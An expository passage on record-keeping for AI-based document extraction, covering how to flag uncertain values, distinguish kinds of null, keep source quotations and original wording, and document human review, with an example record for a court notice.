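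An extraction system can withhold a doubtful value or return a less precise one, such as "March 2027" instead of "2027-03-01". Both options prevent a false detail from reaching the user, but they may also lose a correct one. If the system highlights doubtful values instead, users may assume that it has verified the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns of this and adds that errors a model makes repeatedly are the most likely to go unmarked.

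### What the record should keep

Courts have dealt with well-publicized cases of professional misconduct involving AI tools. Irons and colleagues note that the legal sector has since developed policies that make users responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated answers, and that research and healthcare have similar practices. Someone who has to answer for a value, perhaps years later, needs more than the value itself. A useful record for the judge field in the Leeds notice might look like this.

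| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | null |
| Status | Not stated in the document |
| Source span | "The presiding judge will open the hearing at 10 a.m." |
| Document | Notice of 2 April 2026, all pages received, link to the stored file |
| Extraction | Date, and versions of the model, prompt and schema |
| Risk | Estimated probability of error and the threshold applied |
| Review | Name and date, whole notice read, no change |

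The status matters because a null alone can mean that the document gives no value, that the system did not process the page, that the scan was unreadable, or that a check deleted the value. *BatteryLake* keeps a quotation, a source and a confidence score for each value, but its procedure uses the same symbol for a field that the source does not state and a value whose quotation failed the check. If that symbol reaches the final record, a user could conclude that the source gives no value when the model had only misquoted it.

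The record should also keep the original wording. Price and colleagues converted "≥1%" to 1% and ranges such as "1–5%" to their average, which makes the data easier to analyse but loses information. They therefore published the standardized units as a separate dataset, so users can still consult the values as reported.

The review entry should specify what the reviewer checked. Zhu and colleagues require a reviewer to tick a final confirmation before exporting the data, but no one can tell from the tick whether the reviewer opened the source. Price and colleagues label each experiment as extracted by hand or by a model. When someone had checked only one unusual value against the paper, Price and colleagues kept the model label because the other fields were unchecked.

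If a reviewer corrects a value, the record should keep the model's original answer too. With both versions, the company can recalculate the error rate and recalibrate the scores without labelling the same documents again.
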